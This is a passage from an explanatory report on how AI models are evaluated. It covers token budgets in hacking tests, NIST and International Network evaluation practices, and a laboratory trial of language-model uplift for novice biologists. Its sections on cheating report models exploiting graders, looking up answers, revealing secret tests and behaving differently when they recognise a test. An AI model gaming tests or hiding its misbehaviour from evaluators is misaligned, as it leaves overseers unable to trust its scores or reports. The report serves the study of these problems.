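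The computing budget can matter as much as the prompt. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they normally stop a run at a fixed limit. The limit had little effect on results while models got stuck early. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. UK AISI and the company Irregular had each run their private hacking tasks with much higher limits. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

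The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles between four and five times over that range, and the success rate rises a little over five percentage points with each doubling. A danger threshold of 20% would lie between the two results.

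A fixed token budget also distorts results most on the longest tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of hacking task on which the best models succeed 80% of the time. This was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the apparent speed of progress also depends on the budget.

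More computing doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

UK AISI recommends that evaluators publish the whole curve of scores against token budget, and it is trying to define a minimum budget by checking where a model stops solving harder tasks. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This figure falls as the budget becomes large enough to finish the task, then rises when extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible stopping point for someone who wants to know what is economical. It is less suitable for a danger assessment, because AISI's average run at 50 million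 tokens cost only about $10, and a determined attacker might pay far more for one success.

### Cheating

An agent with access to tools can sometimes score well without the skill a test is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. They used an AI tool to search the agency's old test logs and found two types of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the internet for a walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits the automatic scoring. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, models were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server, but in at least 4.8% of the logs they got credit for crashing the server instead. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating appeared in at most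 0.3% of logs.

This definition leaves out the model's intentions. CAISI argues that a score loses its meaning whenever the model departs from the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule. The effect on scores can be much larger than those log counts. CAISI cites tests by Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, in which scores fell by about 15% after the testers blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks and their answers.

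UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more narrowly, as only actions that are out of scope or that the rules forbid, and it counts attempts as well as successes. Every model that AISI tested this way tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate is not comparable with CAISI's 4.8%, which counts only successful cheating.

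It is still unclear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. CAISI's summary of work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic says that more capable models generally cheated more. Those researchers had made their tasks impossible to pass without cheating, so both results may be right.

Questioning models and reading their reasoning are unreliable ways to detect cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their prohibited actions, the models described these actions as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and uses an automated monitor as well. Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark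 on what an agent may do.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizons

METR (2026) ran into the problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR's version is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Evaluators usually estimate it by fitting a curve such as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

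Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these runs.

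A made-up example shows how much that decision can affect the estimated horizon. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks honestly. In 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly six times, fails honestly six times and cheats eight times. The curve through both success rates gives the horizons below, shown next to METR's real estimates.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Example: success on 16-hour tasks | Example: horizon | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
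|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 6 of 12 (50%) | 16 hours | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 91 hours | over 270 hours |

The last figure in the example is so high because the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks. The curve reaches 50% only beyond them, where there are no data. Two more successes in those 20 runs would raise the horizon from 91 hours to about 1,800. METR's test has the same weakness. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

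Each treatment also makes an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. This is too harsh if the model took a shortcut on tasks it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as proof of the skill. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so its estimate of 71 hours has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

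METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement may well be correct, but METR's own test contributed little to it. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be more informative than any choice of scoring rule, because it would show what the model does when it can't cheat in those ways.

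### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators would then observe misbehaviour in only 2% of their runs. They would underestimate the rate by a factor of five, and a larger sample would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

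Evaluators can measure how often a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no rate. Counting such remarks probably underestimates recognition, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. For example, AISI found that when Claude Opus 4.7 cheated, it rarely wrote any reasoning for doing so. Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic ones, although a difference may have causes other than recognition.

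METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't distinguish a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

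### From a score to a claim about risk

Even if the virology test had none of these faults, a score of 80% would not be enough for the health ministry to call the model dangerous. The ministry would still need answers about laboratory work, safeguards and uplift, and a reason for setting the danger threshold at 75% instead of 60% or 90%.

To predict when models will become dangerous, forecasters often extend a trend in capability against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Costa points out that this requires both figures for the same models, and in a sample of 62 systems, only seven had both a public compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

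*Branching Out*, a NIST paper by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), proposes measurement trees as a way to set out some of these steps. The leaves of a tree are individual results, such as one user's answer to a question. Each higher node stands for a construct and summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, up to a single value at the top. The choice of rule can change that value. If four results of 1, 3, 2 and 2 form two pairs, taking the mean at every step gives 2 and taking the maximum gives 3.

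Their pilot shows how much can depend on one such choice. It rated three language models, each on a different everyday task, for the risk of invalid or unreliable output on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that planned meals scored 6.30 overall. One level down the tree, its scores were 6.30 from scripted tests, 3.39 from people trying to make the model fail and 2.80 from ordinary users. The overall score was the maximum of the three, and the mean would have been about 4.2. Using the maximum also meant that the overall score rested entirely on a small sample. A reader who saw only that score could not know this.

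Greenberg and colleagues don't use the trees to rank models, because the method doesn't yet handle uncertainty. Their rule for comparing trees also leaves many pairs unordered, since one tree counts as lower than another only if it is equal or lower at every node. A tree can't show that its branches are the right ones, and they say researchers must validate the constructs separately. For the ministry, a tree about biological risk would need a branch for trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help, and a high score on written questions couldn't replace the results of those trials.

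## How do agencies and companies agree on good evaluation practice?

Many of the faults described above have known remedies, such as checking the answer key, raising the token budget or reading the transcripts. Readers of a result need to know which remedies the tester used, and they can compare two testers' results only if both used similar methods. On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a draft set of shared practices, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In an automated evaluation, software, not a person, marks the answers.

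NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and third-party evaluators. CAISI also wants it to help buyers of AI systems, because they often rely on test results they can't check. CAISI calls the practices preliminary and hopes evaluators will adopt them voluntarily.

### Nine practices in three stages

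The draft has nine numbered practices. In the first stage, evaluators define their objective (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks that fit it (1.2). The health ministry in the virology example would ask about the model's most dangerous answer rather than its average one. CAISI notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, but it calls measuring such behaviour an emerging practice. At this stage, evaluators should also consider whether the model may have seen the questions in training.

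In the second stage, evaluators design a protocol (2.1), write the code (2.2), run the test and track the results (2.3), and look for bugs (2.4). CAISI gives four principles for the protocol: comparability between models, similarity to real use, cost control, and performance optimization, which is its term for elicitation. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes the results easier to compare, but the prompt may suit one model badly and hide what it can do.

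Cost control can conflict with elicitation too. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a Swiss cybersecurity site, gives a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens per agent as an example of a fixed budget. That limit is reasonable for comparing how much two agents can do with the same resources, but it would be far too low for a danger assessment, since UK AISI found hacking tasks that models solved only with tens of millions of tokens.

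In the third stage, evaluators analyse the results and state their uncertainty (3.1), share details and data (3.2), and qualify their claims (3.3). The statistical advice covers the same two sources of random variation as NIST AI 800-3, but in less depth. The advice on sharing is milder. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), CAISI asks evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and classes releasing transcripts as another emerging practice. Outsiders would need these materials to check a developer's result.

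### What the comments asked for

The draft reflects CAISI's experience of testing models with leading American AI organisations and research at NIST and elsewhere. Anyone could comment on it until 31 March 2026. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the responses, although the law might oblige it to disclose them. The public can therefore easily read only the comments that their writers posted, and can't routinely compare developers' requests with CAISI's decisions. Two groups that posted their comments wanted CAISI to consider more than capability.

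Researchers at Princeton tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and they argue that accuracy is not enough to judge whether an agent is reliable. Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 70 tasks out of 100. One fails the same 30 tasks every time, so a company can give those tasks to its staff. The other fails a different 30 each time, so nobody knows in advance which tasks to reassign.

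The researchers therefore want evaluators to run each task several times (they used five runs), reword the instructions, simulate technical faults and ask the agent how confident it is. They also want reports to show how serious the failures were, because deleting a company's database is much worse than returning a result in the wrong format, even though each counts as one failed task.

Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that errors in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some agents gave correct answers with high confidence but looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers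 removed the tasks with known errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

CAISI treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That makes sense for an evaluator who wants the average score, but an average can't show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. The case for repeated runs is strongest for agents that will work without supervision, though five runs cost about five times as much as one.

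The other comment came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups. NFHA had tried out the draft on a test of language models that recommended houses to buyers. The test looked for racial steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the most important decision is what to measure. An evaluator could follow the draft carefully and still miss discrimination, because CAISI gives no explicit guidance on testing for it.

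The groups ask for tests of disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to identical requests from people of different groups, and of disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group. They want new benchmarks for housing, lending, criminal justice and other fields where mistakes can seriously harm people. They also ask for monitoring after release and human review alongside automatic scoring. In NFHA's test, people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also worried that the test would break if a developer withdrew the model marking the answers.

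A test for disparate treatment would fit the draft well. The evaluator could change only the buyer's race in each request and use software to compare the recommendations. CAISI may be reluctant to add such a test because algorithmic discrimination is no longer among its duties. The groups also ask NIST to "require" several steps, but a voluntary guideline can't require anything.

CAISI appears not to have issued a final version, so it is unclear which of these requests it accepted. In July 2026 the International Network was still referring readers to the January draft. CAISI had promised guidelines on other types of evaluation, and it has begun to produce them under its new name, CAISSI. CAISSI opened a draft on uplift for comment in November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

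### The International Network's guide

Companies had a chance to influence the practices before the public did. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the International Network's members and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss best practices and open questions in automated evaluation. The draft appeared the following month. On 13 February 2026 the Network published the practices its members agreed on and the questions they had left open. CAISI said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including the draft.

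In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with a longer guide, *Best Practice*. It builds explicitly on AI 800-2 but has the narrower purpose of helping third-party evaluators run tests that other people have written.

| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | International Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main readers | Developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators |
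| AI agents | Covered | Left mostly to other documents |
| Analysis and reporting | A full stage with three practices | Some advice, but not on interpreting results |
| Term for drawing out a model's ability | Performance optimization | Capability elicitation |

The Network leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, assessments that need subject experts, and studies of uplift, though it may cover them in later documents. The ministry would find guidance on running its virology questions but very little on the studies it would need to determine whether the model is dangerous. The Network's members seem to have started with the type of test that is easiest to agree on. They acknowledge that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score and away from the property they care about.

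The guide is most specific about elicitation. It expands the usual precaution of tuning on one set of questions and scoring on another into a three-way split. Evaluators explore with a few questions (two to five, for example), use 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. The International Network describes not keeping these sets separate as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

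Following this advice on a small benchmark makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for the final score, about 50 remain. With one run per question and a score of 80%, the margin of error for generalized accuracy rises from under six percentage points to about 11. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For a test this short, an evaluator might do better to tune prompts on a different benchmark of the same kind.

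### Getting the same score in two laboratories

Two laboratories can follow the same guide and still get different results. The Network's members want every evaluator to score answers by the same criteria, but they are more flexible about how the model produces those answers. A standard prompt shows how models respond to that prompt, but finding the most each model can do may require a different prompt for each one. Laboratories therefore have to agree on a test's purpose before its settings.

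Evaluators who use identical prompts may still not be testing quite the same thing. Companies that host a model can limit how much text it processes at once, or store its internal numbers at lower precision to save computing power. A laboratory that runs the model on its own machines may introduce a bug or format the conversation incorrectly. The International Network asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, and to keep complete logs.

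Evaluators should check whether they have received a degraded version of a model by comparing its results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores or other published results. If the exploratory set has five questions, this check can catch only large faults, because one wrong answer lowers the score from 100% to 80%. It also makes the developer's own score a reference point for an outside test. An evaluator who gets a much lower score will sensibly look for a mistake in their own setup, but the developer's score could be wrong instead.

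The Network's members haven't decided whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator should prioritize if it can't afford them all. These gaps are awkward because the guide is for third-party evaluators, who are often short of money. The members also have no reliable way to prevent unintended refusals or to measure evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express in writing.

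### The consortium and formal standards

NIST's research consortium gives companies a more permanent role in this work. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the legal form for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Foreign organisations can join, and the agreement must name every individual who takes part. In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute". FedScoop saw the change as part of a continuing move away from safety under the Trump administration. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest that August.

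NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six task groups for the consortium's relaunch. One is looking for gaps and open questions in evaluation science, another is writing templates for documenting AI models and tests, and a third shares methods for assessing chemical and biological risks. The other three work on formal standards, tools for NIST's AI risk assessment programme, and the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis. By October the consortium also had a Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Its members gave feedback on federal guidance about incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

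Members can say very little about the consortium in public. NIST gives them one approved statement, which includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product, and asks them to submit outside articles for clearance. They may share only NIST's own social media posts about the consortium. These rules make it harder for a company to advertise its membership as an endorsement, but also for a member to tell the public that a task group has settled for a weak practice.

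The task group on formal standards is working on a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A zero draft is an early but thorough text that NIST prepares with interested organisations and then gives to the private bodies that write standards. NIST intends this one as a general framework that can work with international standards on AI testing, and took comments on an outline until September 2025.

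The outline is broader than AI 800-2, since it is meant to help organisations choose between testing and other ways of evaluating a system. NIST notes that some properties are testable in theory but impractical to test, so organisations also need a process for deciding which methods to use. The consultation is also more open, as NIST told contributors that their submissions would become part of the public record. Anyone can in principle find out what a company asked for.

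NIST published another draft on the same subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026. Its method has four stages, in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and builds a set of tests around them. It is meant for many types of AI system, including language models and agents. NIST didn't explain in its announcement how this draft relates to the zero draft, and organisations could end up with several overlapping guides. Developers can also write guidance without a government agency, through the Frontier Model Forum.

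### What developers publish

Agreement on how to run a test is of little use to outsiders if the published report omits the details. Several groups have proposed standard reporting formats, including STREAM, which covers evaluations in the documents that developers publish about their models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) counts STREAM among the formats that cover only part of what a reader needs, and proposes one that combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. Software fills in much of this information from existing sources, because evaluators have rarely adopted formats that they must complete by hand.

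Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations, and then interviewed people who produce or use evaluations to decide what a report should contain. Among other additions, they included a full path from the headline score to the actual measurement. For instance, a report might give GPT-5 a score of 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Their card shows that this figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark, and that it came from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

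Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where they could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, the developers' reports included none of these details, while the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of them.

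Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences may come from legitimate choices, such as different prompts, but readers can't tell which ones do if the settings aren't reported.

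These figures may somewhat understate how much developers report. Reuel and colleagues took the results from a shared database, so a setting that a developer described in a long system card could count as missing if nobody had copied it into the database. Still, a gap this wide suggests that public reporting falls well short of AI 800-2's third stage.

### Industry influence and adoption

When agencies write voluntary practices with companies, they might just adopt what the companies already do, and there are some grounds for suspecting this. CAISI drew on its work with leading developers, met industry representatives before it released the draft, and doesn't plan to publish the comments. It also gives cautious advice about item-level results and transcripts, which developers may be unwilling to release. The Network began with automated tests and postponed the studies that are more directly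 relevant to danger.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that developers know things about evaluation that agencies may not. For example, an agency that has never run a model at scale may not think to check whether a host is serving a degraded version. But developers are not the only experts. The works that the Network recommends to evaluators come mostly from public bodies, universities and non-profits such as METR and RAND. Much of the advice on elicitation comes from UK AISI, and CAISI supplied some of the advice on cheating. Both agencies needed access to models to learn these things, but they didn't need the companies to write the guidance.

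The data from Reuel and colleagues also suggest that the practices do more than describe current habits, since developers' reports don't already include the settings and other details. Developers may well record these details internally and choose not to publish them. If so, they and the agencies could largely agree on how to run a test but disagree about how much outsiders should see, and the agencies can't use a voluntary document to require publication.

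Government buyers and regulators could give the practices more force. CAISI hopes that better evaluations will inform procurement, and a government department that buys AI systems could ask suppliers for reports that follow AI 800-2. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a shared guide could help regulators decide what those words mean in practice.

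It would be hard to tell from a developer's 2026 system card whether the developer had adopted the draft. CAISI based the draft partly on its work with developers, so a card that matches it may only describe what the company was already doing. For example, OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench versions fit the draft's advice to inspect test questions, but OpenAI carried them out to learn why scores had stopped rising. Better evidence of adoption would be developers publishing more of the details they rarely published before January 2026, such as transcripts, results for each question and exact settings. Reuel and colleagues built their system to keep monitoring public reports, so it could show whether developers start to publish more of their settings.

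## How is a model's help to a person measured?

The International Network left uplift studies out of its guide, but the health ministry in the virology example needs them most. The ministry wants to know whether people could do something dangerous with the model that they couldn't do without it. To find out, researchers need to have two groups of people attempt the same task, one with the model and one without.

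Evaluators can report uplift as the difference between the two groups' success rates or as their ratio. Success rates that rise from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% have both doubled, but among 100 people the first rise adds one success and the second adds 40. A reader therefore needs both rates as well as the ratio.

A model's own test score doesn't show how much it helps a person. A model may answer 80% of virology questions correctly but add little if a beginner could find the same answers in a library in an hour. The person also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the best models already outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Those tests cover knowledge and short digital tasks,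 not the practical skill that an experiment takes. A score can also understate a model's help, since a model with a middling score might help a great deal with the one step that stops most beginners.

### Designing the comparison

The usual method is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups differ only by chance. Medical researchers have used these trials for decades, but applying them to AI raises new problems. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found difficulties at every stage. For safety reasons, published studies also often omit details of their methods, which makes them hard to check or repeat.

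Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be used for good or harm. It took place between June and August 2025 and had 153 participants. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The choice of participants determines whom the result describes. Novices have the most to learn from a model, but experts start much closer to success, so a little help could matter more to them. The participants in this trial were novices. 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but most had very little laboratory experience. They were probably better prepared than the average member of the public, and may have been less persistent than someone with a strong motive to cause harm.

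The measured help from a model depends on what the control group can use without it. If that group had no resources, the model would get credit for everything in an introductory textbook. In this trial, the control group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked language models on its laptops and on the network. To prevent help from human experts, the researchers also blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

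If people in the control group use a model anyway, the measured uplift shrinks. Four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. A trial today would also have to deal with search engines that put AI-written answers above the results. Blocking those answers would isolate the effect of AI but make the control group less like ordinary internet users.

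The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the result is closer to what someone who got past the safeguards could achieve than to what an ordinary customer could.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they have to choose stand-in tasks that require similar skills. The participants had five tasks: handling small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial did not test whether they could obtain controlled materials or avoid detection, which an attacker would also have to do.

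Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Most earlier public studies asked participants to write plans or find information, and the few that involved hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. A finished product is better evidence of danger than a plausible plan, but few novices finish, so measuring only finished products yields little data. Hong and colleagues made completion of the core sequence their main outcome and also recorded partial progress. They registered the main outcome in advance so that they could not pick the most striking one afterwards.

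Participants in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but people always know whether they have a chatbot. The assessors, however, judged each result without knowing which group it came from. This prevents bias in the marking but not differences in participants' motivation or confidence. Because participants know which group they are in, there is also reason to distrust their own opinions of how much a model helps. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had only the internet became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had models became less convinced that the models had helped.

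Time limits matter because uplift can mean working faster. If the limit is too short, almost everyone fails and the groups look alike, but with unlimited time the control group may catch up. This trial gave participants 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and unlimited attempts at each task. Before random assignment, all participants also received four hours of training in how to use language models, which is a form of elicitation.

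### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, as is usual in medical trials, because removing dropouts can make the groups unequal.

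The models appeared to help people grow cells. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended regularly, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, and because testing several outcomes makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

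Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, similar in approach to UK AISI's HiBayES. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome would have had with enough data.

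Partial progress is the best evidence that the models helped. The researchers divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent: anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones. A separate analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further. The pattern suggests that the models were most useful for getting started.

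The participants' conversations with the models help explain why this advantage did not last. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes in analysing genetic sequences and recommending specific materials, which participants needed for assembling DNA. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. A beginner may be unable to tell that a fluent answer is wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show movements that text can only describe.

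### How large a trial would have to be

A null result, one with no statistically significant difference, is informative only if the trial was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size the trial's power, and they usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

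Here *p*₀ is the success rate without the model and *p*₁ the rate with it. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0616+0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 317$$

The trial had about 76 people per group, a quarter of that number. However, it used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so needs fewer people (1.645 replaces 1.96 in the formula).

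| Real success rate with models | Ratio to 6.6% | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 1.42 | about 1,500 | about 1,180 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 317 | 250 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 99 | 78 |

The trial was therefore just about large enough to detect a tripling of the success rate on its main outcome. If the models had doubled it, the trial would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting this. The 1.4-fold effect that the researchers estimated for a typical task would have been practically undetectable on the core sequence.

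A larger trial would be expensive. At full attendance, 153 people working 39 four-hour sessions spend about 24,000 hours in the laboratory. With 317 people per group, the total would be about 99,000 hours. Easier tasks, on which more of the control group succeeds, would reduce the number of participants needed to detect a given ratio, but they would be weaker evidence of whether a novice can finish the job.

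Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That is a fair reading if "substantially" means several-fold, and a tenfold increase looks very unlikely. The result does not show that the models gave no uplift, or that they would give none to experts, teams or people with a year to spend. A ministry might tolerate an undetected doubling in novices' completion of procedures for a minor hazard, but not for one that could kill thousands of people.

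One in 15 novices in the control group completed the core sequence with only the internet and a well-equipped laboratory. This also matters to the ministry, because it means part of the risk would exist without any language model.

### Results that go out of date

A benchmark can test a new model within days, but a trial like this takes months to run and months more to analyse. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released stronger models. People also get better at using models with practice, so repeating the trial might give a different result even with the same models.

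There is some evidence that the relevant skills have improved. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) used item response theory to identify what models can newly do. Many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. These gains make it unsafe to apply the 2025 null result to current models. They don't show that current models would help novices more, because in 2025 high scores on paper had not led to many more completed procedures.

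One way to keep up with new models is to make trials easier to repeat. Paskov and colleagues collected solutions from practitioners, including shared libraries of standard tasks and test set-ups with numbered versions. With these, researchers could repeat an old trial and change only the model. They would still need to recruit a new control group each time, because the internet and the participants also change.

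CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is open for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027, according to NIST. Organisations that run uplift studies can still influence it. The 2025 trial suggests that some common rules would be useful. Before recruiting anyone, evaluators could state the smallest effect that would change a decision, and later report whether their study was large enough to detect it. They could also agree on what the control group may use, because studies that set different limits measure different kinds of uplift.

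### DualChem, a cheaper substitute

Few agencies can afford a new laboratory trial for every model, so they also look for benchmarks that might indicate uplift. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. It is the first benchmark from a partnership the two announced in February 2025 under a cooperative research and development agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

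DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts selected them, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale keeps them secret. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge could serve a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions, whereas earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests.

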